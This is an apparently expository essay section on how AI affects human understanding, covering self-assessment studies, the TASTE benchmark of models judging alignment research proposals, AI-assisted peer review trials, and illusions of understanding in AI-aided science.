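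Adults also misjudge how well they do with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments, with 246 and 452 participants, on reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level for the test but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Normally the weakest performers overrate themselves most, but with AI this pattern mostly disappeared. One possible reason is that people judge themselves by the answer on the screen, which is partly the system's work. Someone who writes a good summary with a model's help should therefore write another without it before deciding that they have understood.

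### Agreeing with experts

A model that quizzes a reader also has to mark the answers, which takes judgement when the question is open-ended. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the related skill of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models agreed less often, down to about 41%. Fable 5 did slightly better than chance, and none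 of the other models did clearly better than guessing.

The differences between models may mean little. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The pairs also aren't independent, since some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion.

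Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68% where the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, and another 6% to text that both found confusing. So experienced people misread short proposals in their own field, and could find out by talking to one other reader. The most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, which rereading the proposal wouldn't resolve.

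A score for agreement with experts is hard to interpret when the experts may be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts each pick it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For this to equal 77%, q has to be about 87%. A model that was always right would then score 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. But experts may make the same mistakes. If they all favoured fashionable topics, and fashion was unrelated to merit, they could still agree 77% of the time while a model that was always right scored about 50%. Nobody could tell from the agreement figures which of these two situations was the real one.

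One way around this is to score judgements against how experiments turned out, as studies cited by Baig and colleagues do. Researchers can't yet do this for claims about which approach will align far more capable systems. Neither kind of score measures understanding directly, because a model could understand a proposal and still misjudge its merits.

### AI in peer review

In peer review, models seem better at finding errors than at judging merit. The Alignment Journal's editors describe a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which each of 22,977 papers received one AI review, labelled as such and without a score. The reviews cost less than a dollar each. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, most clearly for finding technical errors. But 49% of the reviewers said the AI had missed things that people would catch.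 Common complaints were that it judged novelty and significance poorly, gave too much attention to minor issues, and misread papers.

The journal plans to use AI first for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a false statement or an inference that doesn't follow. It doesn't expect to stop authors or reviewers from using AI. If specialised AI reports, which cost about $30 each, prove useful, reviewers will see them only after submitting their own first report, so that the AI report doesn't influence theirs. Someone studying a paper could likewise write their own summary before asking a model for one.

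The editors also want to use language models to find reviewers. Existing tools rely heavily on who cites whom, so they can miss people who study the same problem but call it something else. A poor suggestion does little harm, because the editor can ignore it. Readers could also use a model to find someone who might be able to tell whether they have understood an idea.

Later the journal may offer reviewers private comments on their drafts. In 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference, for vague remarks, unprofessional language and criticisms that the paper had already answered, then sent suggestions to reviewers. Of those who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Checking for criticisms already answered is partly a test of understanding,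 because a reviewer who criticises a paper for ignoring something it discusses has misread or skipped part of it. The journal's editors could inspect such comments before sending them, which would be impractical at a large conference.

### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who rely on AI could produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. Scientists may mistake a model's grasp of a subject for their own, a form of the illusion of explanatory depth. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test. They may also think the tools have no point of view, although the tools reflect their training data and the people who built them.

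Messeri and Crockett also feared that science would become a monoculture, as vulnerable to error as a field planted with one crop is to disease. For example, if most newcomers to alignment learn its ideas from the same few models, they may all pick up the same misreading.

One reply is that models now produce and check results that few people could. Scientists have always relied on instruments and specialists they didn't fully understand, and someone who refused to use a result until they understood it would now have to do without some important ones.

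This reply shows that people can have good reason to rely on something they don't understand. Messeri and Crockett were worried about people who wrongly think they understand it. Mathematicians have mostly admitted that they don't yet understand the Riemann proof, so they rely on it without that illusion. They can also trust Lean to reject a false step, however plausible it sounds. Conceptual arguments about alignment have no comparable checker, so a reader who feels they have followed a model's account has much less protection if the account is wrong.

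Some new research may contain results that nobody has understood. Mirror, an automated journal mentioned on the Alignment Journal's blog, publishes interpretability research that language models conduct and write up by themselves. A reader who wants to check whether they have restated one of its papers correctly may have no human author to ask.

### Does the model know more than the reader?

A model has usually learned from far more commentary on a well-known idea than any one person could read. If an idea exists only in two posts and a comment thread, the model has no more material on it than the reader, although it may connect the posts with the author's other writing. It also has no access to what the author has said only in private. Before John Wentworth's reviewers published their review, a model could have learned everything on his blog and still repeated the result he privately thought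 was probably false.

A model's prior knowledge can also distort its answers. When Zyskind replaced the closest earlier paper with one that shared only the topic, some answers named the missing paper anyway. Of those answers, 81% made the open question sound partly studied or left its status unclear, compared with 17% of the others. So even if a reader pastes in an unfamiliar post and asks for an answer based only on that post, the model may describe a better-known idea.

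Consulting several models is a weak safeguard, because they have probably learned from the same posts and mistaken summaries. It is more useful to ask one model to quote the sentence that supports each of its claims and to list any passages that allow more than one reading. The reader can check the quotations in a few minutes. If the text doesn't settle which reading is right, the reader can email the author a specific question.
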